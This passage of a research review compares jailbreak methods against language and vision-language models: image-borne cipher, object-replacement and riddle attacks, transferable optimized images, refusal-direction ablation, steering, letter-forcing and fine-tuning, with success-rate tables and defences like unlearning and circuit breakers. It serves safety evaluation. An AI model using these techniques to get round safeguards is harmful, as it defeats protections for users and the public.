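| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaVA-Mini, a vision model | 0.77 | 100 |
| Mistral | Mixtral | 0.63 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.63 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 0.17 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CodeLlama | 0.05 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral | 0.04 | 0 |

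The full gain on LLaVA-Mini suggests that adding vision left the inherited refusal direction largely intact. A text model that is given vision may therefore keep its vulnerability to activation edits. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction taken from a related model reached an ASR of 81 percent on written AdvBench requests, compared with 66 percent for the model's own direction.

In these tests, transfer required overlap above the random level, but the amount of overlap didn't predict the size of the gain. Llama Guard 3, for example, had little overlap but still lost most of its ability to detect harmful requests. Its success rate is the share of harmful requests it labelled safe, so it isn't comparable with the chat models' rates.

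In Shnaidman and colleagues' test, a direction from a diffusion model had no effect on Llama 3 8B, and CodeLlama helps to explain why. Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2, whose architecture is very similar to Llama 3.1's, but the direction still didn't transfer. Separate training alone can therefore be enough to prevent transfer.

### Success rates of image-borne attacks

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests four attacks that hide the meaning of a request in pictures. One writes the request in symbols and supplies a key. Two others replace an object or a printed word in a picture and rely on the surroundings to suggest what was there. For instance, a banana might replace the loaf in a photograph of a baker's oven. The fourth presents the missing concepts as visual riddles. None needs access to the model's weights.

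The researchers used HarmBench requests and built text versions of the attacks for comparison. Three language models judged the replies, and only full compliance counted as success. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded within five tries. For the riddle attack, a request instead counted as a success if any combination of candidate riddles worked.

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
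|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, image | 8.2 | 40.9 | 14.5 | 97.5 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Cipher, text | 5.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Replaced object, image | 11.5 | 4.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Replaced lettering, image | 14.4 | 12.9 | 48.6 | 32.8 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Replaced words, text | 16.9 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Riddle, image | 13.2 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
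| Riddle, text | 24.5 | 39.6 | – | 67.9 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| HADES | 2.0 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 11.0 |
| FigStep | 3.8 | 45.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 49.1 |

Azulay and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that safety training on text doesn't automatically cover harmful meaning in images. The strongest support is that the cipher succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 about four times as often in images as in text. But the image version beat its text version in only 11 of the table's 23 comparisons, and many of the differences are small. The choice of model and disguise generally affected success rates more than whether the disguise was an image or text.

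Extra tries also raised the image cipher's success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 15.1 percent of requests with one try to 40.9 percent with five. The definition of success may also vary, because according to the paper's appendix on replaced lettering, partial compliance counted too.

A low success rate can mean that a model misunderstood the task rather than recognized the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the task in 25 percent of its replies when riddles were presented as text and 60 percent when they were presented as images. A model could therefore become easier to attack this way as it gets better at reading images, even if its safety training doesn't change.

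### Refusal signals when a picture is present

Azulay and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B and measured how closely activations matched it at the end of the input. In the late layers, the match was strongest for harmful text and weaker for harmful images. When the dangerous object had been replaced, the match fell close to the lowest level they measured. In a separate test on Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the original object remained prominent in the middle layers after the replacement. The model may therefore infer the hidden meaning without triggering refusal.

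The measurements don't establish that the weaker signal caused the harmful replies. About half or more of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses to the two kinds of replacement image were misunderstandings, so the average signal may include many requests that the model never recognized as harmful. Testing for causation would require restoring the refusal signal during successful attacks and checking whether the model refuses.

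Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) intervened on a different direction in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. For each prompt, they measured how adding an image changed the decoder's activations. In all five models, harmless and jailbreak images shifted activations in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99). This shift partly overlapped with a refusal direction calculated from text alone (average similarity of 0.35).

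The researchers then tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on requests that it refused without an image. Adding a jailbreak image reduced refusals to 15.9 percent. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images raised them to 61.9 percent, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect. Image attacks may therefore work partly through a change that any image causes. The shift directions from LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B each failed when applied to the other model.

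The size of this result depended heavily on the judge. With phrase matching, subtracting the image shift raised refusal by an average of 41 points across the models and layers tested. With a language model as judge, the average gain was 8 points, because that judge had already counted many evasive replies as refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) reports that multimodal models also decline questions because the picture doesn't contain the answer, so a count of refusals can mix these replies with refusals on safety grounds.

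### Whether an image that works on one model works on another

Images with optimized pixels often fail on models other than the one an attacker used to make them. Lin and colleagues made such images on LLaVA-1.5 7B and tried up to 100 of them for each request on other models. With a standard optimization method, the attack succeeded about half the time on three open models that use an encoder and a projector, and about 7 percent of the time on Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

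Their improved method made little practical difference on closed models, succeeding on 1 to 3 percent of requests on GPT-5, 1 to 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 to 19 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the set of requests. Lin and colleagues found that very small changes to the pixels or to the original model's weights could make a jailbreak image fail. They conclude that the optimization exploits details specific to one model.

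They class Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL as early-fusion models and suggest that the difference in architecture hinders transfer. But both models have a separate image encoder, so their resistance may instead come from different safety training.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, had more success with a single image that they made on Qwen2-VL 7B and used for every request. They moved, rotated and resized the image during optimization so that it wouldn't depend on exact pixels, and rewarded replies for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording. Part of the result comes from text they added to each request. The table shows their average success rates, in percent, across four open models that they didn't use to make the image.

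| Requests | Plain request | Added wording only | Added wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6 | 25 | 58 |
| SafeBench | 41 | 41 | 72 |

The image itself added about 30 points on both sets. On AdvBench, most of the added wording's effect came from one model, LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 91 percent of requests without the image. On three small commercial models, the full attack raised average success from 20 to 32 percent. That test left out the most harmful requests and seems to have used only about 50 per model, so the gain on any one model could be due to chance.

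Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on AdvBench. Lin and colleagues never exceeded a 3 percent success rate, even with 100 images per request, while Cui and colleagues reached 36 percent with one. The added wording alone succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on this model, so the image was essential. The image was made using an earlier Qwen model, which may have helped, since *VISOR++* (2025) notes that earlier successes with transfer involved models with almost identical architectures. But the image also reached 30 percent on GLM-4.1V, which is from an unrelated family, so a closely related source model isn't always necessary.

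Attackers can try readable pictures on any model that accepts images, but Azulay and colleagues did not study whether a picture that succeeds on one model also succeeds on others. Their results differed greatly between models, which suggests that success on one would be a poor guide to success on another.

### The missing comparison

No study fairly compares strong image attacks with activation edits on one multimodal model, using the same requests and judge. Han and colleagues come closest. In their tests, the HADES images alone succeeded 3.4 percent of the time, and adding the decoder edit raised the rate to 61.6 percent. But HADES is a weak attack on many current models, with success rates of 2 to 32 percent in tests by Azulay and colleagues. The 61.6 percent also comes from the edit and the images combined, so it doesn't measure the effect of an activation edit alone.

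Other studies apply both techniques to the same model but use the activation edit as a defence. Zhu and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with optimized images and steered its decoder towards refusal. Under the strongest attack, their method reduced the attack success rate to 7.3 percent, while a defence that converted images to text left it at 37.3 percent. This is evidence that steering can counteract an image attack, but it doesn't show how often steering away from refusal would succeed on the same requests.

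*VISOR* (2025) and its successor *VISOR++* optimize images to have effects similar to those of steering vectors, so using a finished image doesn't require access to the model's activations. If such images could reproduce the effect of edits that remove refusal, the results of those edits would help predict how effective image attacks could be.

Qwen3-VL-32B would suit a direct comparison. Azulay and colleagues have measured image attacks on it and calculated its refusal direction, which they used to track refusal during those attacks. The comparison would remove that direction while the model answers the same 159 HarmBench requests in plain text, with the same three judges and five tries per request. It would also need random edits as a control and a separate count of misunderstandings. It should also include requests whose harmful meaning appears only in the picture, where the decoder edit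 has so far been much less effective.

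## The kinds of harmful request each attack unlocks

An average attack success rate can hide large differences in what an attack achieves. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on half the questions asked of a model that refuses to discuss baking bread. The model may now answer every question about loaves and none about rolls, and its recipes may call for the wrong amount of yeast. If its training data never covered sourdough, no attack can make it produce a reliable sourdough recipe. Researchers therefore need to measure separately which categories of request a model stops refusing, whether its answers are specific and correct, and whether it had the relevant knowledge.

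### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven involve safety or content policy, such as refusing to help with crimes, write hate speech or give unqualified professional advice. The other four involve requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. For each kind, the researchers calculated a direction by comparing the model's activations on 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

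On Gemma, different types of harmful request had distinguishable directions that overlapped to varying degrees. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Among the seven safety and policy categories, the similarity between different kinds ranged from 0.39 to 0.92. It was 0.92 between requests for help with crimes and requests for hate speech, but only 0.13 between general safety requests and requests with missing information.

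These differences depend on more than subject matter. Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to keep their subjects but prompt a different kind of refusal, then recalculated the steering direction. Using the new direction changed the reason given in Gemma's refusals, in one case from ethics to an inability to perform physical actions.

The directions had similar effects on how often the models refused. The researchers tested them on 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each group. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the first group and 93 to 100 percent of the second, whichever direction they added. Most directions had much the same effect on Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction from requests with missing information, which raised refusals to only 65 and 70 percent on Llama and didn't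 raise them on Qwen.

Strong steering exaggerates the similarity, because every direction eventually makes Gemma refuse nearly everything. At a moderate strength, all 11 directions made it refuse more than 90 percent of the first group, but refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38 to 82 percent, with the direction from professional advice causing the most.

### What ablation leaves behind

Joad and colleagues also removed a single direction based on safety requests and tested each kind of refusal separately. They used 47 requests of each kind, and the table shows the percentage that the models still refused.

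| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| General safety, first dataset | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| General safety, second dataset | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Unsafe requests from an over-refusal test | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Treating the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
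| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Missing information | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No definite answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |

Gemma had refused all these requests before ablation, so its column shows the effect directly. The researchers reused the same requests on Llama and Qwen, which may have answered some of them without ablation.

The edit removed most safety refusals on Gemma but left a third to nearly half of the refusals in the last four rows. Joad and colleagues conclude that those refusals depend on additional components in the activations. Another likely reason some refusals remained is that ablation can't give a model missing information or a new ability. If a user asks for a summary of a file but doesn't attach it, the model should ask for the file with or without the edit. The classifier that scored the replies sometimes labeled such requests for clarification as refusals.

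The researchers next removed directions derived from other kinds of request, one at a time, and measured refusals on a mixed set of requests covering all 11 kinds. The table gives the percentage of refusals that disappeared with each removal.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 14.1 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Hate speech | 0.4 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
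| Potentially inappropriate topics | 1.3 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.0 | 19.5 | 8.2 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 3.1 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| All 11 kinds in equal numbers, average of five samples | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five samples | 78.9 | 65.5 | 51.4 |
| Selected requests from one safety dataset | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |

On Gemma, the direction from professional-advice refusals removed no refusals, even for requests for professional advice. Its failure on other categories is therefore little evidence for Joad and colleagues' interpretation of the low rates, which is that a direction from one kind of refusal transfers poorly to others.

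Drawing the direction from all 11 kinds of harmful request usually worked better than drawing it from one, but the choice of examples mattered at least as much. According to the paper's summary, a direction drawn evenly from all the kinds removed 81.1 percent of refusals on Gemma, 69.5 percent on Llama and 87.1 percent on Qwen. But in the detailed results, the Gemma and Llama figures come from the best sample of short questions, and the Qwen figure comes from the selection from one safety dataset. The evenly mixed directions averaged only 35 to 46 percent.

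A direction from a single dataset can therefore suppress many kinds of refusal if the examples suit the model. On Gemma, the direction from the selected requests removed 75.8 percent of refusals, while another from the same dataset removed 1.8 percent. A low ASR in one harm category may mean that the researcher chose poor examples, not that the model protects that category well.

### Harm categories under activation edits

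Jenny and colleagues give the clearest breakdown by type of harm for an activation-space attack. They used a language model to sort the 520 AdvBench requests into three categories. The table shows the percentage of requests to which Llama 4 Scout gave an actionable answer, as judged by a human reader, with and without the edit.

| Category | Requests | No edit | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, chemical agents and killing | 58 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
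| Cyberattacks and bypassing security | 236 | 8.0 | 39.8 |
| Misinformation and discrimination | 226 | 8.0 | 27.9 |

The edit raised the success rate by 32 percentage points for cyberattacks, 24 for weapons and 20 for misinformation and discrimination. The weapons gain has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it isn't clearly different from either of the other two. The edit also had more tries per request than the baseline, which favors it in every category.

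Jenny and colleagues suggest that cyberattack requests succeeded most often because the model's training included a lot of code. The definition of success may also contribute. A reader can usually tell whether a script addresses the request, but "actionable" is harder to apply to a misleading article because the text itself is the harmful product. The overall success rate of 32.8 percent is also weak evidence about weapons requests, which make up only 11 percent of the total.

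Random steering produces a more uneven pattern. When Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the model complied with fraud requests 13 percent of the time but with requests about sexual content or economic harm only 0.1 percent of the time. Each category contained only ten requests, so a single request that the model always answered would give its category a rate of 10 percent. The figures may therefore reflect a few unusually easy requests.

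A vector that worked on one category was usually little better than chance on another. But Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each succeeded on the same weapons request, and the averaged vector worked on many of the other 99 requests. On Falcon3 7B it succeeded 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for random vectors. Averaging probably cancels effects specific to each vector and keeps a component that weakens refusal across categories. On Qwen2.5 32B, however, the averaged vector did worse than random ones.

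### Why prompt results are hard to compare by category

Prompt studies often include several categories of harm without reporting a success rate for each. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) wrote 210 questions, 30 in each of seven categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy and government decisions. They compared complete questions with unfinished sentences that invite the model to continue. Leaving the sentence unfinished raised the overall attack success rate from 26.4 to 38.4 percent. The paper breaks down its results by model and wording but not by category, so readers can't tell which kinds of harm the attack unlocked.

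*Guardrails Under Test* reports a result for one category, terrorism, where claiming a research purpose produced a 25-point gain. Jenny and colleagues found a 24-point gain for weapons, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the studies used different models, requests and definitions of success.

The activation and prompt results would not be comparable if different judges scored them, even if the categories were identical. Kim and colleagues had four judges score the same set of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unfinished prompts. The ASR was 18.1 percent when scored by an automated moderation service, 47.1 percent when scored by people, and 55.2 and 63.3 percent when scored by two language models. This 45-point range is far larger than the 16-point gap between the highest and lowest categories in Jenny and colleagues' study.

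The success rate also depends on the threshold for harm. Kim and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0 as a success, which produced the 38.4 percent figure. The rate would fall to 25.0 percent if only scores above 0.5 counted, and to 17.5 percent if only scores above 0.8 counted. Jenny and colleagues required an actionable answer, a much stricter standard than a score just above 0.

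Models often completed the harmful sentence before refusing to continue. A judge that looks for refusals might count such a reply as a failed attack, while one that looks for harmful content would count it as a success. This could distort a comparison between categories if models refuse late more often in some than in others.

Comparing the attacks by category would need more requests per category than existing studies use, even if both attacks were tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge. With success rates of about 30 percent, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two categories takes more than 300 requests in each.

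### How letter-only answers suppress refusal

The format of an answer can determine whether a model refuses a question about hazardous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied this using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also used an open-ended version of each question, with the four options removed and the wording changed where necessary.

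Llama 3.1 8B refused open-ended questions about 10 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B about 1 percent. When the researchers supplied answer options and told the models to reply with only a letter, both almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused.

This suggests the models had at least some of the knowledge missing from their open answers. However, recognizing a correct option is easier than producing an answer, and a random guess is right one time in four, so a model that can answer 60 percent of the questions will score about 70 percent if it guesses the rest. A low score doesn't prove the knowledge is absent either, since researchers have recovered biology knowledge from models trained to forget it.

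The instruction to reply with a letter had a much larger effect than the sentence introducing the exam question as multiple choice. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly with a letter, the probability of starting with a typical refusal word was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. With only the introductory sentence added, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52.

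Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a one-letter reply can't begin with "I cannot". But the model's activations changed too. In an earlier layer, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused, about 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, and about 0.03 for harmless questions.

To test whether choosing a letter interferes with refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On Llama, the probability of a refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The ten heads therefore seem to suppress refusal, but disabling them restored only a small part of it. On Qwen, the letter instruction also made the model commit to an answer, but the activation differences were much weaker and disabling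 the heads did not restore refusal.

A high score on a letter-only exam is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but not that it will help with an open request. Testing a jailbreak only in this format would also be misleading, because the model might answer almost every question without an attack.

### Whether the answers are correct

A detailed, confident reply can still be wrong. In one weapons example from Jenny and colleagues, the automated filter counted replies from dozens of settings of the activation edit as answers. The highest-ranked replies gave detailed instructions, while the lowest-ranked ones only suggested taking a training course. Ranking or reading replies can separate specific answers from vague ones, but it can't establish that a procedure works. StrongREJECT has the same limitation, because it scores how specific and convincing a reply is.

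Testing dangerous instructions in practice would be unsafe, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics or biology, applied jailbreaks, and checked the answers. They also reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous objects, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse them without any extra training. The drop in accuracy is called the jailbreak tax:

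tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answers. Suppose a model originally gets 80 of 100 baking questions right. After refusal training and a jailbreak, it answers 90 of them and gets 54 right. The ASR is 90 percent, but accuracy among the answers is 60 percent, so the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25 percent.

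On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR's rewritten prompts caused an accuracy loss on school mathematics that reached 91 percent, while filling the prompt with many examples of compliance caused little loss. Nikolić and colleagues found large losses mainly from attacks that substantially changed the instructions, even though the researchers had told the attacking models to leave the original question intact. Two attacks with nearly the same ASR could therefore differ greatly in how useful their answers were.

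The most capable models lose much less accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 prompt attacks on five biology and science exams, using whichever of ten ways of asking scored best for each attack. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its original accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7 percent. Many of the attacks encoded the questions, and the more capable models decoded them more reliably.

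Accuracy generally fell more on questions that required reasoning. Averaged over all models, it fell by 21.8 percent on the exam that depended most on reasoning and by 12.0 percent on the one that depended most on recall. The researchers caution that five exams are too few to establish the pattern, since they also differed in subject and length.

A strong prompt attack can get past filters with almost no loss of model accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' best attack evaded Anthropic's deployed filters on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced exam accuracy by only 2 percent on Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Because the exams were multiple choice, they show that the model kept its knowledge and reasoning but don't test whether it would write a complete and correct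 harmful procedure.

The equivalent loss of ability from an activation edit is easier to measure, because researchers can test the edited model on an ordinary benchmark. Arditi and colleagues found little loss on most chat models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses on reasoning models. These results don't show which kind of attack preserves more ability, because the prompt studies used other models and benchmarks. Researchers could compare the attacks directly with the method Nikolić and colleagues developed, by training a model to refuse mathematics, applying each attack in turn and measuring accuracy on the same problems.

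### Harmful tasks that take many steps

Most jailbreak benchmarks score one reply to one request. An AI agent may search for information, run programs and correct its mistakes over dozens of steps. The instructions at each step can look harmless even when the whole task is not, so a benchmark of openly harmful requests may miss the danger. Such a benchmark may also overstate the danger from a model that agrees to a task but can't finish it.

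Small losses of accuracy can add up over a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the rate for each step to 90 percent, the agent will finish only 12 percent of the time. The drop would be smaller for an agent that can fix its mistakes.

The limited evidence on whether jailbreaks make agents less capable is mixed. Nikolić and colleagues cite results from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful agent tasks, that show little loss of ability but cover only one jailbreak method. In a preliminary test of one agent task, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40 percent across a selection of prompt attacks. They used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, so the result measures how much the prompts impaired its work, not how often they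 overcame refusal.

An activation edit can act at every step of a task, whereas a jailbreak prompt may lose influence as new text and tool results accumulate. But if the edit slightly disrupts reasoning, it would disrupt it at every step. Single-reply tests can't show which effect matters more. Researchers would need to run both attacks on the same agent and record how often it refuses, makes an error and completes the whole task.

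## Whether resistance to one kind of attack implies resistance to the other

Developers cannot test a model against every attack, so they would like to infer its resistance to one kind from its resistance to another. The available results only partly support this. Models trained to resist jailbreak prompts have often remained easy to jailbreak by editing their activations, but one method of training against activation edits also made models harder to jailbreak with prompts. Fine-tuning defeated almost all of these defences.

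### What a success or a failure can prove

Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on the model that refuses questions about baking bread, and the best prompt gets answers to 20 percent of the questions. The best possible prompt must do at least as well, but it could do far better. Now suppose removing the refusal direction gets answers to 60 percent. Some set of activations therefore leads the model to write out the recipes, but there may be no prompt that produces those activations, because text can produce only some of the values that an attacker with control of the computation can set.

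Two relations hold for the success rates:

best prompt found ≤ best possible prompt ≤ best possible edit

best edit found ≤ best possible edit

The best possible edit does at least as well as the best possible prompt because someone with full control of the activations could copy those the prompt produces. But neither line compares the best edit found with the best possible prompt. In the bread example, the best possible prompt could succeed anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of the time, so the edit's 60 percent is not an upper limit on what prompts can achieve. On Llama 3 8B, for example, Piras and colleagues' adaptive prompt succeeded far more often than removing one direction did.

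Tampering could still give a useful estimate if strong tampering attacks nearly always did at least as well as strong prompts on the same model. Che and colleagues compare this approach to structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the expected load. Experiments are needed to determine whether tampering provides a similar safety margin for language models.

### Eleven attacks on models with biology knowledge removed

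In their main experiment, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. Adding one model released by other researchers gave them 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways and measured how far its score rose on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions.

Five of the attacks were prompts, including GCG and PAIR. The other six were forms of tampering:

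- An embedding attack, which changes the vectors that enter the first layer without requiring them to match any real text
- A latent attack, which makes similar changes at a later layer
- Pruning, which deletes the weights that seem least important
- Fine-tuning on harmless text
- Two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one that updates all the weights and one that trains a small set of added weights (LoRA)

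Every attack was universal. The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly, using the most successful version from each unlearning method. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3 8B) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
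| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed to remove almost completely when the model was tested only with prompts. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) was the only method in the table that resisted tampering, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty writing fluently.

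The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers, to measure how much the 11 attacks had in common. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation. One component would have explained all of it if each model had a single level of robustness that determined how well every attack worked, while nearly 11 would have been needed if the attacks had nothing in common.

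The attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, but this figure is hard to generalize. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs, so one would expect them to resemble each other. The most important component also separated the two kinds of biology fine-tuning from all the other attacks.

The success rates of different prompt attacks were closely correlated across the models (0.78 to 0.97). The success rates of embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text also correlated positively with those of prompt attacks, though these correlations were more varied and generally weaker. Models that resisted changes to their activations therefore tended to resist prompt attacks as well.

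### Which attacks gave conservative estimates

A correlation can help rank models, but it doesn't show how badly any of them would do under the best prompt. To estimate that, a tester wants an attack that does at least as well as prompts on almost every model. In Che and colleagues' tests, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did so on 64 of the 65 models. They describe only fine-tuning as giving a conservative estimate of a model's worst case under prompts. The embedding and latent attacks were more useful for predicting which models were most vulnerable to prompts.

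The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers behind the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the secret attack were weaker than before, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success, so these two attacks would have given some warning of a prompt attack the testers had never seen.

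The researchers also used the results of four attacks together to predict the highest success rate that any prompt attack would reach on a model. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Including tampering did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success rate, probably because prompt attacks already predict each other well.

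The predictions worked less well for a different test of biology knowledge, the UK AI Security Institute's own set of questions. Tampering results on the WMDP questions mostly predicted models' performance on this test only weakly. Tampering results for biology may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to cyberattack requests.

### The same attacks on refusal

Unlearning results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the models were choosing answers to exam questions rather than deciding whether to help with a harmful request. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

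Three components explained 96 percent of the variation in attack success, but with only nine models, this is less informative than the 89 percent for unlearning. There was no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The strongest evidence that success with one kind of attack predicts success with the other comes from unlearning rather than refusal.

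Fine-tuning again gave a conservative estimate of how well the five prompt attacks would do. It did at least as well as the best of them on eight models, and the exception was the model that already complied with everything. It did not generally do better than Cascade, a commercial prompt attack that spreads a request over several turns. Success rates for tampering correlated with those for Cascade, so tampering helped identify the weaker models, but it underestimated what a strong prompt attack could do to them. It could also underestimate any future prompt attack that improves on those tested.

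### Nine forms of tampering on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues built the TamperBench benchmark to measure how much harm an attacker could get from an open model without ruining its other abilities. They attacked each of 21 models in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one was an embedding attack. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's score on a difficult knowledge exam by no more than 10 percent.

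The most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, including on five versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had hardened against jailbreaks or tampering. A smaller set of tests on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning, so greater size did not protect those models.

The limit on lost ability affects the result. Without it, the version of Qwen3 8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning answered only 18 percent of the exam questions correctly, down from 59 percent. Such a model might agree to every request but give little useful help. A low harmfulness score can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that a model refuses more. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had a lower average score than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.76 compared with 0.84), but it refused about as often. Its answers were vaguer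 and less convincing.

Fine-tuning was more effective than the attack on activations. Full fine-tuning on harmful data scored 0.82 on average, and LoRA scored 0.81. The best method, which teaches a model to comply when a request contains a jailbreak-style instruction, averaged 0.84. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

This comparison doesn't show that activation edits in general are weaker than fine-tuning. The embedding attack changes only what enters the first layer, so every later layer can still respond to a harmful request. Directional ablation, which removes the refusal signal wherever it appears, was not among the nine attacks. Its permanent form changes the weights, so the distinction between activation edits and fine-tuning depends partly on how the attacker makes the change.

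### Circuit breakers

Developers can defend a model by training it against the attacks they expect. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead disrupted the activations that lead to harmful text, whatever attack produces them. They argue that ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still produce harmful outputs if someone gets past the refusal.

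Their method, representation rerouting, starts with a copy of the original model. When the new model processes harmful text, training penalizes any similarity between its activations and the original model's. When it processes ordinary text, training penalizes any difference. The penalty is

harmful text: max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations)

ordinary text: distance between new and original activations

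In the earlier two-dimensional example, a harmful text might produce the activation (7, 4) in the original model. Training could move it to (−4, 7), which is at right angles to the original because −4 × 7 + 7 × 4 = 0. Later layers then receive an unfamiliar activation, and the model tends to write nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent. One column covers a Mistral model that other researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG.

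| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, trained against GCG | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
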